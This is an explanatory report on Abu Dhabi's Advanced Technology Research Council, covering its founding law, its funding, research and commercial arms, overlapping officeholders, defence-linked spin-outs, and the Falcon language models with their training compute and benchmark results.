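# Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council as AI model builder and policy voice

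## The council, its legal powers and its place in Abu Dhabi's government

The Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC) is a government body of Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It funds research in fields from cryptography to rocket engines. Its applied research arm, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), develops Falcon, a family of language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to generate their own). The council's secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, advises the UAE President and speaks publicly about AI governance. The council therefore both funds AI models and takes part in the debate over the rules for them, which raises the question of who could check its models independently.

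The council presents its AI models and its policy work as parts of one record. ATRC's undated profile, *Science and Technology into Sovereign Capability*, lists among its "breakthroughs" since 2020 the release of the Falcon models and the first Governance of Emerging Technologies Summit, which the council convened. A government body can fund AI models, build them, speak about AI policy or regulate AI developers, but doing one of these does not give it the power to do another. The law that created the council is the best source for which of them it may do.

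### The emirate, the federation and the Executive Council

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. The federal government has a president, a cabinet and ministries, and it acts for the whole country on the subjects the constitution assigns to it. Each emirate keeps the remaining powers and has its own ruler, government and laws. An Abu Dhabi law has no force in Dubai or Sharjah.

The ruler of Abu Dhabi has also been the federal president since the federation began in 1971. Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan held both offices in 2020, and ASPIRE, the council's programme management arm, notes in its summary of the founding law that he issued it as Ruler of Abu Dhabi. It is therefore an emirate law, even though the federal president signed it.

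Other officials also hold posts at both the federal and emirate levels. WAM, the state news agency, listed several such titles in *Hamdan bin Mohammed attends Advanced Technology Research Council meeting in Abu Dhabi* (2026), its report on an October 2026 council meeting. It lists Hamdan, the Crown Prince of Dubai, as deputy prime minister and minister of defence, which are federal posts, and as chairman of Dubai's Executive Council. It lists Al Bannai as Adviser to the UAE President for Strategic Research and Advanced Technology Affairs and as secretary general of ATRC. He thus advises the head of the federation while holding an emirate post at the council, but the council's founding law does not link the two roles.

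Abu Dhabi's Executive Council is the emirate's cabinet. The ruler decides its membership by decree, and re-formed it this way in 2023 (Abu Dhabi Government, *The Official Gazette*, 2023). Heads of government departments sit on it. An October 2019 decree, for example, made the new chairman of the Department of Government Support a member (Abu Dhabi Government, *The Official Gazette*, 2019). In 2020 the council's chairman was the Crown Prince, Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who has since become ruler and UAE President. The Executive Council approves draft laws before the ruler issues them, and its chairman appoints the people who run a number of public bodies, including ATRC.

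### What Law No. 14 of 2020 allows the council to do

Sheikh Khalifa issued Law No. 14 on 20 May 2020, and it took effect the same day. The Crown Prince formed the first board and appointed Al Bannai as secretary general in two resolutions of the same date. The law's English text and both resolutions are in the same issue of the Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2020).

Article 2 gives the council an "independent corporate personality" and full legal capacity, so it can sign contracts, hold bank accounts and go to court in its own name. It also places the council under the Executive Council, which may move it under any other body it chooses. The National's *UAE President establishes Advanced Technology Research Council* described the new body as an "independent authority", which readers could easily mistake for independence from the government. State-owned airlines usually have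 their own legal personality too, and they are not independent of the state either.

Article 1 defines the council's field, "Research and Development in the Field of Advanced Technology", very broadly. The definition covers work aimed at practical and commercial results in engineering, communications, artificial intelligence, robotics, aerospace, food, pharmaceuticals, construction, energy and petrochemicals, "among many other industries". It also covers academic research with no commercial aim. The law predates the first Falcon model by about three years and does not mention language models, but developing one falls well within this definition.

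(The English version of Article 1 has an odd opening, which claims to add these definitions to a law of 2013. The Arabic text, in Abu Dhabi Government's *الجريدة الرسمية* (2020), has no such reference and begins with an ordinary definitions clause. The English line looks like a slip in translation or editing, and nothing turns on it.)

Article 4 lists the council's eleven functions. They fall into five kinds, though not neatly. Item 6, for instance, concerns both public money and the running of projects.

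| Kind of function | Items in Article 4 | What the council may do | Approval that the item requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing policy | 1 | Propose general policy, strategic plans and initiatives for advanced-technology research and development | Executive Council |
| Setting priorities | 2 | Decide which research fields come first in the emirate, in line with the government's aims | None named |
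| Funding | 3, 4, 7, 9 | Write the standards for research contracts; draw up financing programmes; approve grants to academic institutions and individuals; build partnerships with financing institutions | Executive Council, for the contract standards |
| Carrying out research | 5, 6, 10 | Run research programmes; launch and supervise initiatives that the government finances; sign agreements with research institutions at home and abroad | None named |
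| Investing | 8, 11 | Found companies, laboratories and incubators or take a share in them; attract investment; carry out strategies for commercial activity and intellectual property | None named |

As the last column shows, Article 4 itself requires the Executive Council's approval only for policy proposals and contract standards. Under that article, the council can award a grant or launch a research programme without asking each time. The Executive Council also has other controls, chiefly its approval of the council's annual budget and strategic plans under Article 6.

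The law therefore clearly allows the council to fund and build models, two of the roles at issue. Its investing functions also let it own companies that sell what its researchers make. Under Article 10, the council's financial resources include the returns on its investments and a yearly appropriation from the government. The council thus has a financial interest, at least on paper, in the success of the technology it develops.

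The council has a weaker legal basis for speaking on AI policy. Item 1 covers proposals about research and development, though the Arabic is a little more specific than the English and refers to the research and development *system*. This clearly includes a plan for funding AI laboratories, but not a rule about what a bank must tell customers when it uses AI to refuse them a loan. Rules on testing a model before its release are harder to classify, because testing is part of development but release may not be. Item 1 is also about advice to the Executive Council, and none of the eleven functions is to speak publicly on AI governance for Abu Dhabi, let alone for the UAE.

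### Why these powers do not make it a regulator

In AI oversight, a regulator is a body with legal power to set binding rules for developers, inspect them, and stop or penalise them. Law No. 14 gives the council no power to license, inspect or penalise AI developers. Under this law, a private company that trained a language model in Abu Dhabi with its own money would need no permit from the council, and the council could not demand its test results or fine it. Other laws might bind the company and other bodies might enforce them, but the council's founding law does not give it that role.

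Item 3, on the "controls and standards" for research contracts, is probably the best evidence for the contrary view, but it gives the council power only over people who want those contracts. The council could, for example, require safety tests of every model that a researcher builds under a contract it finances, provided the Executive Council approved the standard. A developer who does not need the money could ignore that requirement, which is usually not possible with a regulator's rules.

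Under item 6, as worded in the gazette, the council launches, approves and supervises initiatives "which are financed by the government", so private research falls outside the item. Official descriptions have stretched this power. ASPIRE, for example, says the council "will oversee all R&D activity in the emirate". Falcon presumably falls within item 6, but its supervisor and developer belong to the same organisation, so the item cannot provide independent oversight of Falcon.

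The hardest wording to interpret is in Article 6, under which the board may "approve the legislations related to the Council's function" and submit them to the Executive Council. Under the same article, strategic plans, the budget and the organisational structure go to the Executive Council *for approval*, but those two words are missing for legislation, in both the Arabic and the English. The omission seems unlikely to mean that the board can make rules by itself and merely inform the Executive Council, because the clause requires submission "in accordance with the legislations in force", which points back to the emirate's ordinary route for making law. The clause also covers only legislation about the council's own work, so it is probably not meant to give the council authority over private AI developers.

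Under Article 6, the board also approves proposed "fees, tariffs and prices" before they go for further approval. These are more naturally read as payments for services or the use of facilities than as the licence fees regulators commonly charge, since there is no licence here to charge for.

ATRC's present functions do not include regulation, but this could change quickly. A clause at the end of Article 4 allows the Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, to delete, add or transfer functions. On its face, this means that the Executive Council could make ATRC a regulator, or take research away from it, without a new law from the ruler. ATRC may also delegate some of its powers to another government body, or outsource some to the private sector, if the Executive Council agrees.

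### The board and the secretary general

Under Articles 5 to 7, a board of directors manages the council. The board has at least five members, including its chairman and the secretary general, and the chairman of the Executive Council appoints them for renewable three-year terms. The board's chairman may invite outsiders to attend meetings without a vote.

The board's main job is to approve strategic plans, the draft budget, the organisational structure and proposed fees, and to send them to a higher authority. It can form committees from its own members or other people, and delegate some of its powers to the secretary general.

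The secretary general runs the council from day to day. He too is appointed by the chairman of the Executive Council, not by the board, which he reports to and votes on as a member. He drafts the plans, the budget and the organisational structure, and he hires experts and consultants and sets their pay. He also represents the council "before Courts and third parties", which is the closest the law comes to authorising him to speak publicly on the council's behalf.

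The secretary general's most relevant power for AI policy is in the seventh item of Article 7, which lets him propose "legislations", regulations, policies, decisions and circulars related to the council's competencies. He would draft a proposed rule on AI research and submit it to the board, on which he sits. The board would approve it and submit it to the Executive Council. If the proposal needed a full law, the ruler would issue it after the Executive Council had agreed. The secretary general cannot bind an outside developer on his own, but the person who writes the first draft of a rule often has more influence over it than their formal powers suggest.

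This makes the council a legal adviser on research policy, in the sense that the law gives it that role. Al Bannai's advice to the President is a separate channel. Both channels give the head of an organisation that builds AI models access to the people who could regulate those models, though neither channel is itself a form of regulation.

### The authority it replaced, and changes since 2020

Law No. 29 of 2019, which Sheikh Khalifa issued on 30 October 2019, had created an earlier research body, the Abu Dhabi Research and Development Authority. The emirate's Department of Education and Knowledge (ADEK) was to manage it, and ADEK's *The Abu Dhabi Government Announces the Establishment of the Abu Dhabi Research* (2019) announced plans for an innovation lab, a research fund and "virtual research institutes". Law No. 14 repealed the earlier law less than seven months after it was issued. The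 repeal clause does not cover staff or assets, but ASPIRE says the new council absorbed the old authority.

Much of the wording carried over. Both laws have a clause on proposing policy, one on setting priorities and one on approving grants, in nearly the same terms. The differences show what the government wanted to change:

- The 2019 authority came under a department, and its policy proposals went to that department first. ATRC submits its proposals directly to the Executive Council.
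- The authority had no power to found companies. ATRC does, in item 8 of Article 4.
- The authority handled the intellectual property from research that it *funded*. ATRC handles the intellectual property from research that it *carries out* or takes part in.
- The authority could have a board of trustees, whose role was to advise. ATRC must have a board of directors, which manages it.

Together, these changes turned an organisation that mainly funded research into one that could also do the research and own the companies that sell the results. The 2020 law also gave it a more direct line to the cabinet, but did not create a separate body to check the research.

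No amendment to Law No. 14 had been publicly reported by December 2026, but this is weak evidence that the research council's powers are unchanged. A short amendment to an administrative law may appear in the emirate's gazette without press coverage, and the Executive Council can change the research council's functions without amending the law. It is safest to treat the 2020 text as the best public account of the research council's powers, though a later resolution may have changed some details.

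In 2024 the ruler created the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC), with Al Bannai as a member. According to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law*, AIATC develops and implements policies and strategies for research, infrastructure and investment in AI and advanced technology. Its role overlaps heavily with ATRC's power to propose policy and set research priorities.

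ATRC continued to operate under its own name, with its three arms, ASPIRE, the Technology Innovation Institute and VentureOne. By late 2026 it had a director general, Shahab Abu Shahab, as well as a secretary general. The 2020 law does not mention the post of director general, but it allows the secretary general to delegate powers in writing to senior employees, and the organisational structure is a matter for the board and the Executive Council.

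The council had also taken on work for the whole country. The UAE joined the International Science Council, a global association of scientific bodies, in July 2026, and WAM's *UAE advances science ecosystem through global partnerships, national talent, strategic innovation* (2026) reports that ATRC became the country's representative there. In November the council launched a talent programme at a festival it organised with the Ministry of Education. Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi launches program to shape Emirati scientists and engineers* called the programme a "national initiative", and part of it runs in schools across the UAE. An emirate body can evidently act for the federation when the federation asks it to. Neither task involves regulating AI developers or gives the council any power of inspection or sanction.

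### Terms for AI models

A model's type partly determines how much oversight it needs and how much is possible.

A **language model** is a program that predicts text. During training, developers give it a huge amount of text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The program predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. After enough adjustments the model can continue almost any text plausibly, and further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. The "180B" in Falcon 180B stands for 180 billion parameters.

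An **open-weight model** is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run after accepting the licence. The developer may still keep the training data and training code private, and the licence may forbid some uses. Open weights make oversight easier in one way, because outsiders can test the model without the developer's help, and harder in another, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

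**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For the common design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a rough formula is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and about four when the software calculates the adjustments. A model with 10 billion parameters and one trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Compute is a useful measure because outsiders can often estimate it from published figures, but it is an imperfect measure of ability because better data or methods can get more out of the same number of operations.

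A **frontier model** is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. A downloaded model stays the same after release while competitors keep improving, so it can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next. Whether a developer is a frontier developer depends on how its models compare with the best ones available when they came out, not on a large budget or government ownership.

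## ASPIRE, the Technology Innovation Institute and VentureOne

Law No. 14 lets the council fund research, carry it out and own the companies that sell the results. The council has set up and owns an arm for each task. A Falcon model can therefore go from public funding to a paying customer without leaving the organisation.

| Arm | Launched | Chief executive in 2026 | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
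| ASPIRE | November 2020 | Stephane Timpano | Chooses problems, awards research grants, runs competitions |
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | 2020 | Najwa Aaraj | Does the research and builds prototypes |
| VentureOne | January 2022 | Reda Nidhakou | Licenses TII's technology or builds companies around it |

### How work passes from one arm to the next

Nidhakou described the intended route in Computer Weekly's *Inside Abu Dhabi's fast-track formula for deep-tech startups*. ASPIRE first works with government bodies, companies and likely users to pick a problem. TII's researchers then develop a prototype or a proof of concept. VentureOne checks whether the product could work on a larger scale, tests it with clients and designs a business model. New companies get their early funding from within the group, which he thinks gives them time to test the technology and hire.

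He said the hardest step is turning a working prototype into a product that a customer can use. Many prototypes fail because their designers did not plan for the client's existing systems or for compliance rules. VentureOne tries to solve this by placing its engineers and advisers alongside the client's staff.

TII's *Advanced Technology Research Council Announces New Commercialization Arm* (2022) gave VentureOne the job of monetising all the intellectual property from TII's centres "and beyond". VentureOne can license a technology to an existing business or grow a start-up until it can sell its own products. According to ATRC's *About VentureOne*, it also seeks venture capital and other outside investment. Those investors might well ask for test results before investing, but they would have little reason to publish them.

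This is the group's own account of how it works, and actual projects may differ. Neither of the two companies described below, AI71 and TACTICA AI, seems to have started with a problem chosen by ASPIRE.

### ASPIRE's grants and the university researchers who depend on them

In Inc. Arabia's *ASPIRE's Stephane Timpano On How The MENA Can Help Shape Global Standards*, Timpano said that ASPIRE's staff identify industry problems, bring researchers together, test solutions under measurable conditions and move them towards use. For academics in Abu Dhabi, ASPIRE is mainly a source of grants.

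The best figures are for 2021. ASPIRE's *ATRC Awards AED 40M to 53 R&D Projects Across Key Sectors* reported that the council awarded AED 40 million (about US$11 million) to 53 of 370 proposals, or about one in seven. Six of the awards went to young investigators and totaled AED 1 million, so the other 47 averaged about AED 830,000.

The rules on who may apply are narrow:

- The main grant, the ASPIRE Award for Research Excellence, is open to full-time faculty at higher education institutions in the emirate. ASPIRE pays up to AED 1 million over at most three years, or AED 400,000 for education projects.
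- The Young Investigator Award has the same employment condition, and ASPIRE limits it to people who finished their doctorate or equivalent within the past six years. Applicants should also name a faculty mentor.

Professors at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a graduate university in Abu Dhabi, meet the employment condition, but professors in Dubai and researchers at think tanks or campaign groups do not.

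No published figure shows what share of AI research at Abu Dhabi's universities this money pays for. The 2021 announcement covered eight sectors, including information and communication technology, but did not break down the AED 40 million by sector. An equal split would have given information and communication technology AED 5 million, and AI would have been only part of that. This is a guess about one round, and ASPIRE does not appear to have published totals for later ones.

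ASPIRE's larger commitments to universities are mostly in other fields. It is paying more than AED 200 million over five years for three "virtual research institutes", which it presented as covering biotechnology, precision medicine and food. That comes to about AED 40 million a year, as much as the whole 2021 grant round. It has also funded four visiting professorships, in energy, aerospace, mobility and sustainability.

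The competitions are closer to AI. According to Khalifa University, the November 2025 edition of the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League, which ASPIRE organises with ATRC, had a prize pool of US$2.25 million and research teams from ten countries. The teams race driverless cars, which is a kind of AI research but has little to do with language model safety.

The grants matter for oversight because university researchers are the people in Abu Dhabi most likely to have both the skill to test Falcon and the freedom to publish the results. A computer scientist who found a serious fault in a Falcon model might have to ask the council that owns it for their next grant. Nothing suggests that ASPIRE has turned down an applicant for criticising the council, and in 2021 it used reviewers from research institutions around the world, which gives applicants some protection. But one of the criteria is relevance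 to Abu Dhabi's strategic priorities, and people who hope for a grant may hold back criticism without anyone asking them to.

The universities have other ties to the council as well. Al Bannai joined Khalifa University's board of trustees in 2020 and has also sat on the governing council of United Arab Emirates University, which hosts two of the three virtual institutes. My best guess would be

 that such ties weigh more with a university's managers than with individual researchers, who rarely deal with trustees.

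### TII's research centres, staff and budget

Forrester's *Abu Dhabi launches technology commercialisation arm, new research centres* lists TII's seven original research centres as quantum computing, autonomous robotics, cryptography, advanced materials, digital security, directed energy and secure systems. In January 2022 the council added propulsion, alternative energy and biotechnology. Some names have changed since, and ATRC's *Our Structure* lists the centre that works on Falcon as "AI and Digital Science". It is one of ten, so language models are only part of what TII does. Its directed energy researchers, for instance, built a prototype radar for finding unexploded landmines.

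TII grew quickly. In 2021, its first full year, it signed 65 partnership agreements, produced more than 200 publications and filed five patents. For 2024, the European research association EARTO lists the whole council as having 1,417 employees, 68 patent applications, 60 industrial partners and four spin-off companies, so these figures are not directly comparable with TII's.

EARTO lists the council's income as "N/A". There do not appear to be public figures for the council's yearly government appropriation, TII's budget, the number of people who work on Falcon or the amounts VentureOne invests in its companies. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much public money goes into building Falcon or how much of it pays for safety testing.

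### AI71: selling services built on Falcon

ATRC launched AI71 in November 2023, a few months after TII released the first Falcon models. Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* explained that the company's job was to build products on those models and sell them to large organisations.

The sales argument is that customers keep control of their data. A health authority may not want to send patient records to a model that runs on a foreign company's servers. Falcon's weights are open, so the authority can run the model on machines it controls, and AI71 can sell it the software and support to do so.

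By 2026 AI71, which had products for government, healthcare and construction, was one of four companies in VentureOne's portfolio. The others were QuantumGate (cybersecurity), SteerAI (autonomous vehicles, including for defence) and Nabat (restoring damaged ecosystems). Inc. Arabia's *VentureOne's Reda Nidhakou On The Power Of Coordinated Collaboration To Accelerate Progress* credited VentureOne and the four companies with contracts worth "hundreds of millions of dirhams", more than 200 staff and a dozen partnerships. These totals are for the whole group and come from a promotional profile. AI71's own revenue, profit and customer list do not appear to be public.

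AI71 gives the council a commercial reason to care about Falcon's reputation. If an outside tester showed that a Falcon model leaked private data, AI71 could lose sales. It therefore has a good reason to want such faults fixed, though not necessarily published.

Customers can often act as a check by testing a product and refusing to buy it, but that check is probably weaker here. Middle East AI News pointed out that the Abu Dhabi government owns ATRC and TII and is also a large potential customer for products built on Falcon. A department that rejected AI71's software on safety grounds would be rejecting the work of another part of its own government.

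### TACTICA AI: from an EDGE product to a TII spin-out

TACTICA AI sells decision-support software, mainly for defence and security. The software combines satellite images, sensor readings, video and public information into one picture of a situation and recommends what to do next. Part of it is "agentic", meaning the AI model can choose and carry out a series of steps, such as picking data sources and running analysis tools, instead of only answering a question.

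EDGE, the Abu Dhabi defence group that Al Bannai chairs, presented TACTICA at the IDEX arms fair in 2025. Chaouki Kasmi, one of two EDGE presidents Defense Talks quoted on the launch, stressed its use of Falcon. EDGE's *TACTICA AI* describes a tool that lets an operator mark an area by voice command. The software, "powered by" Falcon, then finds objects in the imagery, infers links between targets and sends alerts.

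In May 2026 TACTICA AI reappeared as a start-up. Middle East AI News' *TII spinout TACTICA AI brings Agentic AI to mission-critical ops* called it a TII spin-out and reported that TII had developed its underlying technology in less than 35 days. That is hard to reconcile with EDGE's launch of the product more than a year earlier. TII may have rebuilt an existing EDGE product, or the 35 days may cover only part of the work. No public account seems to explain how the product moved from EDGE to TII, or who owns the start-up now.

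VentureOne's role in TACTICA AI is also unclear. Neither Inc. Arabia's profile nor ATRC's list of VentureOne launches includes it, so it may not have gone through the commercial arm.

The link to EDGE continued after the spin-out. TII's *From Deep Science to Defence Deployment* (2026) announced that TACTICA AI would exhibit at Eurosatory, a defence fair in Paris, with SIRBAI and CENTAURE.AI, two other start-ups based on TII's research. SIRBAI coordinates fleets of autonomous systems, including swarms, and CENTAURE.AI analyses feeds from cameras and other sensors to detect threats. TII described all three as supporting EDGE's "wider defence and security ecosystem". It also said that a human makes the decision in all three companies' systems, but described CENTAURE.AI as able to execute some responses as well as recommend them. How much a human decides in practice would depend on how each customer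 sets up the software.

On 12 October 2026 Sheikh Hamdan, the Crown Prince of Dubai, received a briefing on TACTICA AI at an ATRC meeting in Abu Dhabi. Al Bannai and Kasmi also attended, as did the federal minister for AI and the director of Sheikh Hamdan's office as defence minister. WAM (2026) reported that the presentation covered uses in defence, security, crisis management and city operations, but did not report a purchase.

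It is unclear whether TACTICA AI has paying customers yet. In a May press release carried by the Malaysian news agency Bernama, *TACTICA AI Introduces Region's First AI Platform for Mission-Critical, Real-Time Operational Decisions* (2026), the company said its software was "already active in operational environments" but named no user. Its announced partners, Safran of France and Satim of Poland, supply geospatial technology, so they are not evidence of sales.

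### The Falcon Foundation

TII announced the Falcon Foundation in February 2024 at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. The foundation was to be a non-profit supporting open-source generative AI, starting with Falcon. As a founding member, TII committed US$300 million to fund projects, according to the institute's *UAE's Technology Innovation Institute Launches 'Falcon Foundation'* (2024). That is about AED 1.1 billion, more than 25 times the council's 2021 grant round.

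The Falcon Foundation was compared at the time to the Linux Foundation, which supports the Linux operating system. Many competing companies fund and help run the Linux Foundation, so no single company controls it. A Falcon Foundation run the same way could have given outsiders a real say over Falcon, including how developers test it before release.

TII described the governance only in general terms. It promised "transparent governance models" and cooperative decision-making among contributors, but did not name a board, other founding members or any voting rules. It also said that AI professors and industry figures would act as ambassadors, who promote a project but normally have no power to stop a release.

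Almost all public coverage of the foundation dates from its launch, and there appears to be no public list of grants, annual report or statement of how much of the US$300 million TII has paid. The foundation may have worked without publicity, or TII may have spent the money on Falcon under another name. Until someone publishes the foundation's accounts and rules, it is best to treat the US$300 million as a promise and not to count the foundation as a check on TII.

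### People who hold posts in several places

| Person | Post | Latest date for which the post is confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Faisal Al Bannai | Secretary general of ATRC | October 2026 |
| Faisal Al Bannai | Adviser to the UAE President | October 2026 |
| Faisal Al Bannai | Chairman of EDGE | Mid-2026 |
| Faisal Al Bannai | Chairman of AI71 | February 2024 |
| Chaouki Kasmi | Chief innovation officer of TII and co-founder of TACTICA AI | October 2026 |
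| Reda Nidhakou | Chief executive of VentureOne and of Nabat | 2026 |
| Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed | Chairman of the Executive Council and member of ATRC's board | 2024 |

Al Bannai's government posts are the easiest to confirm, since both WAM and Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026) listed them in October 2026. His position at EDGE predates the council. He was the group's managing director and chief executive when he became secretary general, according to EDGE's *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai Appointed as Secretary General* (2020). He moved up to executive chairman in January 2022. Hamad Al Marar now runs EDGE day to day, and WAM's *National Drug Enforcement Authority Chairman explores EDGE's latest technologies* (2026) listed him as managing director and chief executive in November.

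The AI71 post is less certain. *H.E. Faisal AlBannai*, a World Governments Summit speaker profile, lists him as chairman of AI71 for three sessions in 2024, including a round table on responsible AI, but he may have left since. At the time, he led the council that owned Falcon, chaired the company that sold services built on it and spoke about responsible AI under both titles.

His role at EDGE probably matters more today. EDGE sells weapons and surveillance technology, it has marketed a product that runs on Falcon, and TII's start-ups support its business. As secretary general of TII's parent body and chairman of EDGE, Al Bannai has responsibilities to both the developer and one of its most important industrial partners. These could conflict if TII's researchers judged a model too unreliable for military use but EDGE wanted to use it.

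Before EDGE, Al Bannai founded DarkMatter, an Abu Dhabi cybersecurity company. Reuters reported in January 2019 that DarkMatter had run a hacking operation for the UAE government, with former US intelligence employees on its staff and activists and journalists among its targets. The company denied carrying out offensive operations. The Reuters report was published before TII existed, so it is not evidence that DarkMatter's staff later moved to the institute.

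Kasmi's career shows how closely the organisations are connected. He spoke for TACTICA as an EDGE president in 2025, and by October 2026 he was a senior executive at TII and a co-founder of the start-up that uses TII's technology. Such moves are common where universities and companies work together, and can help research reach users. Many universities require staff to declare these interests and keep them out of decisions about their own companies. TII may have similar rules, but none appear to be public.

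The overlap also extends to the body that supervises ATRC. ATRC's *Executive Board* lists Sheikh Khaled, the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi, first among the members in 2024. He also chairs the Executive Council, Abu Dhabi's cabinet, whose chairman appoints the board. If he is still on the board, he helps draw up the plans that the Executive Council then approves.

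## The council as model builder: the Falcon models

TII has released Falcon models every year since 2023. The early models were large for their time, and the biggest came close to the best in the world. Most of the later ones are small, and TII mainly compares them with other open-weight models. Whether the council counts as a frontier developer therefore depends a good deal on which Falcon model is being considered.

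The table lists the main models for which TII's technical reports give both the size and the amount of training text. The last column is 6 × parameters × training tokens.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 1.5 trillion | 6.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Falcon-40B | 2023 | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
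| Falcon-180B | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Falcon2-11B | 2024 | 11 billion | 5.5 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 2025 | 7.6 billion | About 12 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 2025 | 33.6 billion | About 18 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

### The 2023 models

TII's engineers started building their training software in August 2022 and began training in December, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes the three models that resulted. Most of the training text came from the web. The researchers collected about five trillion tokens of English web pages, filtered out duplicates and poor-quality text, and published an extract of 600 billion tokens for others to use. They also documented the training in detail, which few developers of such large models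 were doing by then.

TII trained the first generation of Falcon models in Amazon's cloud, using 384 Nvidia A100 chips for each of the two smaller models and up to 4,096 for Falcon-180B. These models depended on computers rented from a US company, though the council now presents Falcon as an example of sovereign capability.

In TII's tests, Falcon-180B beat Meta's Llama 2 and came close to PaLM-2 Large, one of Google's best models at the time. Almazrouei and colleagues called it, to their knowledge, one of the three best language models in the world, along with PaLM-2 Large and OpenAI's GPT-4. That ranking was plausible but uncertain, because they compared Falcon-180B with GPT-4 on only a limited set of tasks and, as they warned, developers run the same tests in different ways.

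Axios' *UAE wants to disrupt the AI superpowers* reported in September 2023 that the first Falcon release had surprised many people. TIME wrote a year later that the Falcon models were, by some metrics, the best open-source models when they came out. TII also advertised Falcon's first place in a ranking of open models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

Falcon no longer holds these rankings. In 2025 Gulf News' *UAE's Falcon Arabic AI model to outcompete Middle East rivals*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Falcon had dropped out of the top 500 on Hugging Face's leaderboard. The drop probably looks worse than it was, since the leaderboard had thousands of entries, many of them lightly modified copies of a few popular models. The same article's report that Falcon had far fewer users than Meta's models is harder to discount.

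### Smaller models in 2024 and 2025

Falcon 2 followed in 2024 and was much smaller. In *Falcon2-11B Technical Report*, Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) explain that they designed the model to run on a single mid-range chip. They trained it on up to 1,280 A100s, less than a third of the number TII had used for Falcon-180B. Falcon2-11B did better overall than the older Falcon-40B and beat Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, although the latter two are smaller models. A companion model could also interpret images.

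The researchers were slightly less open about the data this time. For the last 500 billion tokens they used a "proprietary mixture" of general, technical, code, mathematics and reasoning text, which outsiders cannot inspect.

Falcon-H1, from May 2025, changed the design by running two methods side by side in each layer and combining their outputs. The first is attention, which most language models rely on and which compares each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that work. The second, a state space model, keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token. This takes much less computation for long texts, but the summary can lose details.

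TII's researchers trained small test models with each of the 21 ways they were considering to split the available capacity between attention, the state space part and the rest of the layer. The models did best when attention got one eighth of the capacity, the smallest share tested. The finished family ranges from 0.5 billion to 34 billion parameters, and its two largest sizes handle up to 256,000 tokens of text at once.

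The technical report, *Falcon-H1* (2025), compares the 34-billion-parameter model with larger open-weight models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama). These are some of the scores for the base versions, before the training that teaches a model to follow instructions:

| Test | Falcon-H1-34B | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest competition mathematics (MATH level 5) | 40.7 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 18.8 |
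| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.7 | 42.3 | 39.7 | 36.5 |
| Short programming tasks (HumanEval) | 70.1 | 59.2 | 59.8 | 57.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.5 | 86.0 | 83.2 | 78.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.5 | 89.8 | 90.1 | 80.5 |

These are good results for a model of this size, especially in programming, but they are uneven. Falcon-H1-34B had the lowest score of the six models in the full comparison on school mathematics, but the highest on the hardest competition problems. TII's summary that the model "rivals or outperforms" models twice its size is fair as an average, but a customer would need to test it on their own task.

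Falcon-H1 shows how much methods had improved since the first generation. The smallest model in the new family, with about half a billion parameters, scored 55.0 on MMLU and 60.2 on GSM8K. Malartic and colleagues report 56.9 and 21.5 on the same tests for Falcon-40B, which is almost 80 times larger. The two teams may have run the tests slightly differently, and newer training data often contains more text that resembles test questions. Even so, most of the gap in mathematics is probably real.

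### The reasoning, Arabic and Emirati models of 2026

In January 2026 TII announced Falcon H1R 7B, a reasoning model. Such models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computing power per question but usually helps with mathematics and code. TII (2026) reported that the model scored 88.1% on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, against 86.2% for a ServiceNow model about twice its size. The problems had been public for almost two years by then, so they might have been in either model's training data. In its headline, TII called Falcon H1R 7B the best 7B model in the world, a claim limited to models of that size.

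Falcon's claim to lead is strongest in Arabic. TII released an Arabic model in May 2025. *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic* (Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers made it by further training an existing Falcon model on text that people originally wrote in Arabic. They recommend this approach to organisations with limited budgets because it avoids training a model from scratch.

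Its successor, Falcon-H1 Arabic, came out on the same day as the reasoning model. TII (2026) reported an average of 75.4% for the 34-billion-parameter version on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, ahead of Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B. Those two models were more than a year old at the time, so TII could have chosen harder comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter version beat models from Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which is probably the result that matters most in the region.

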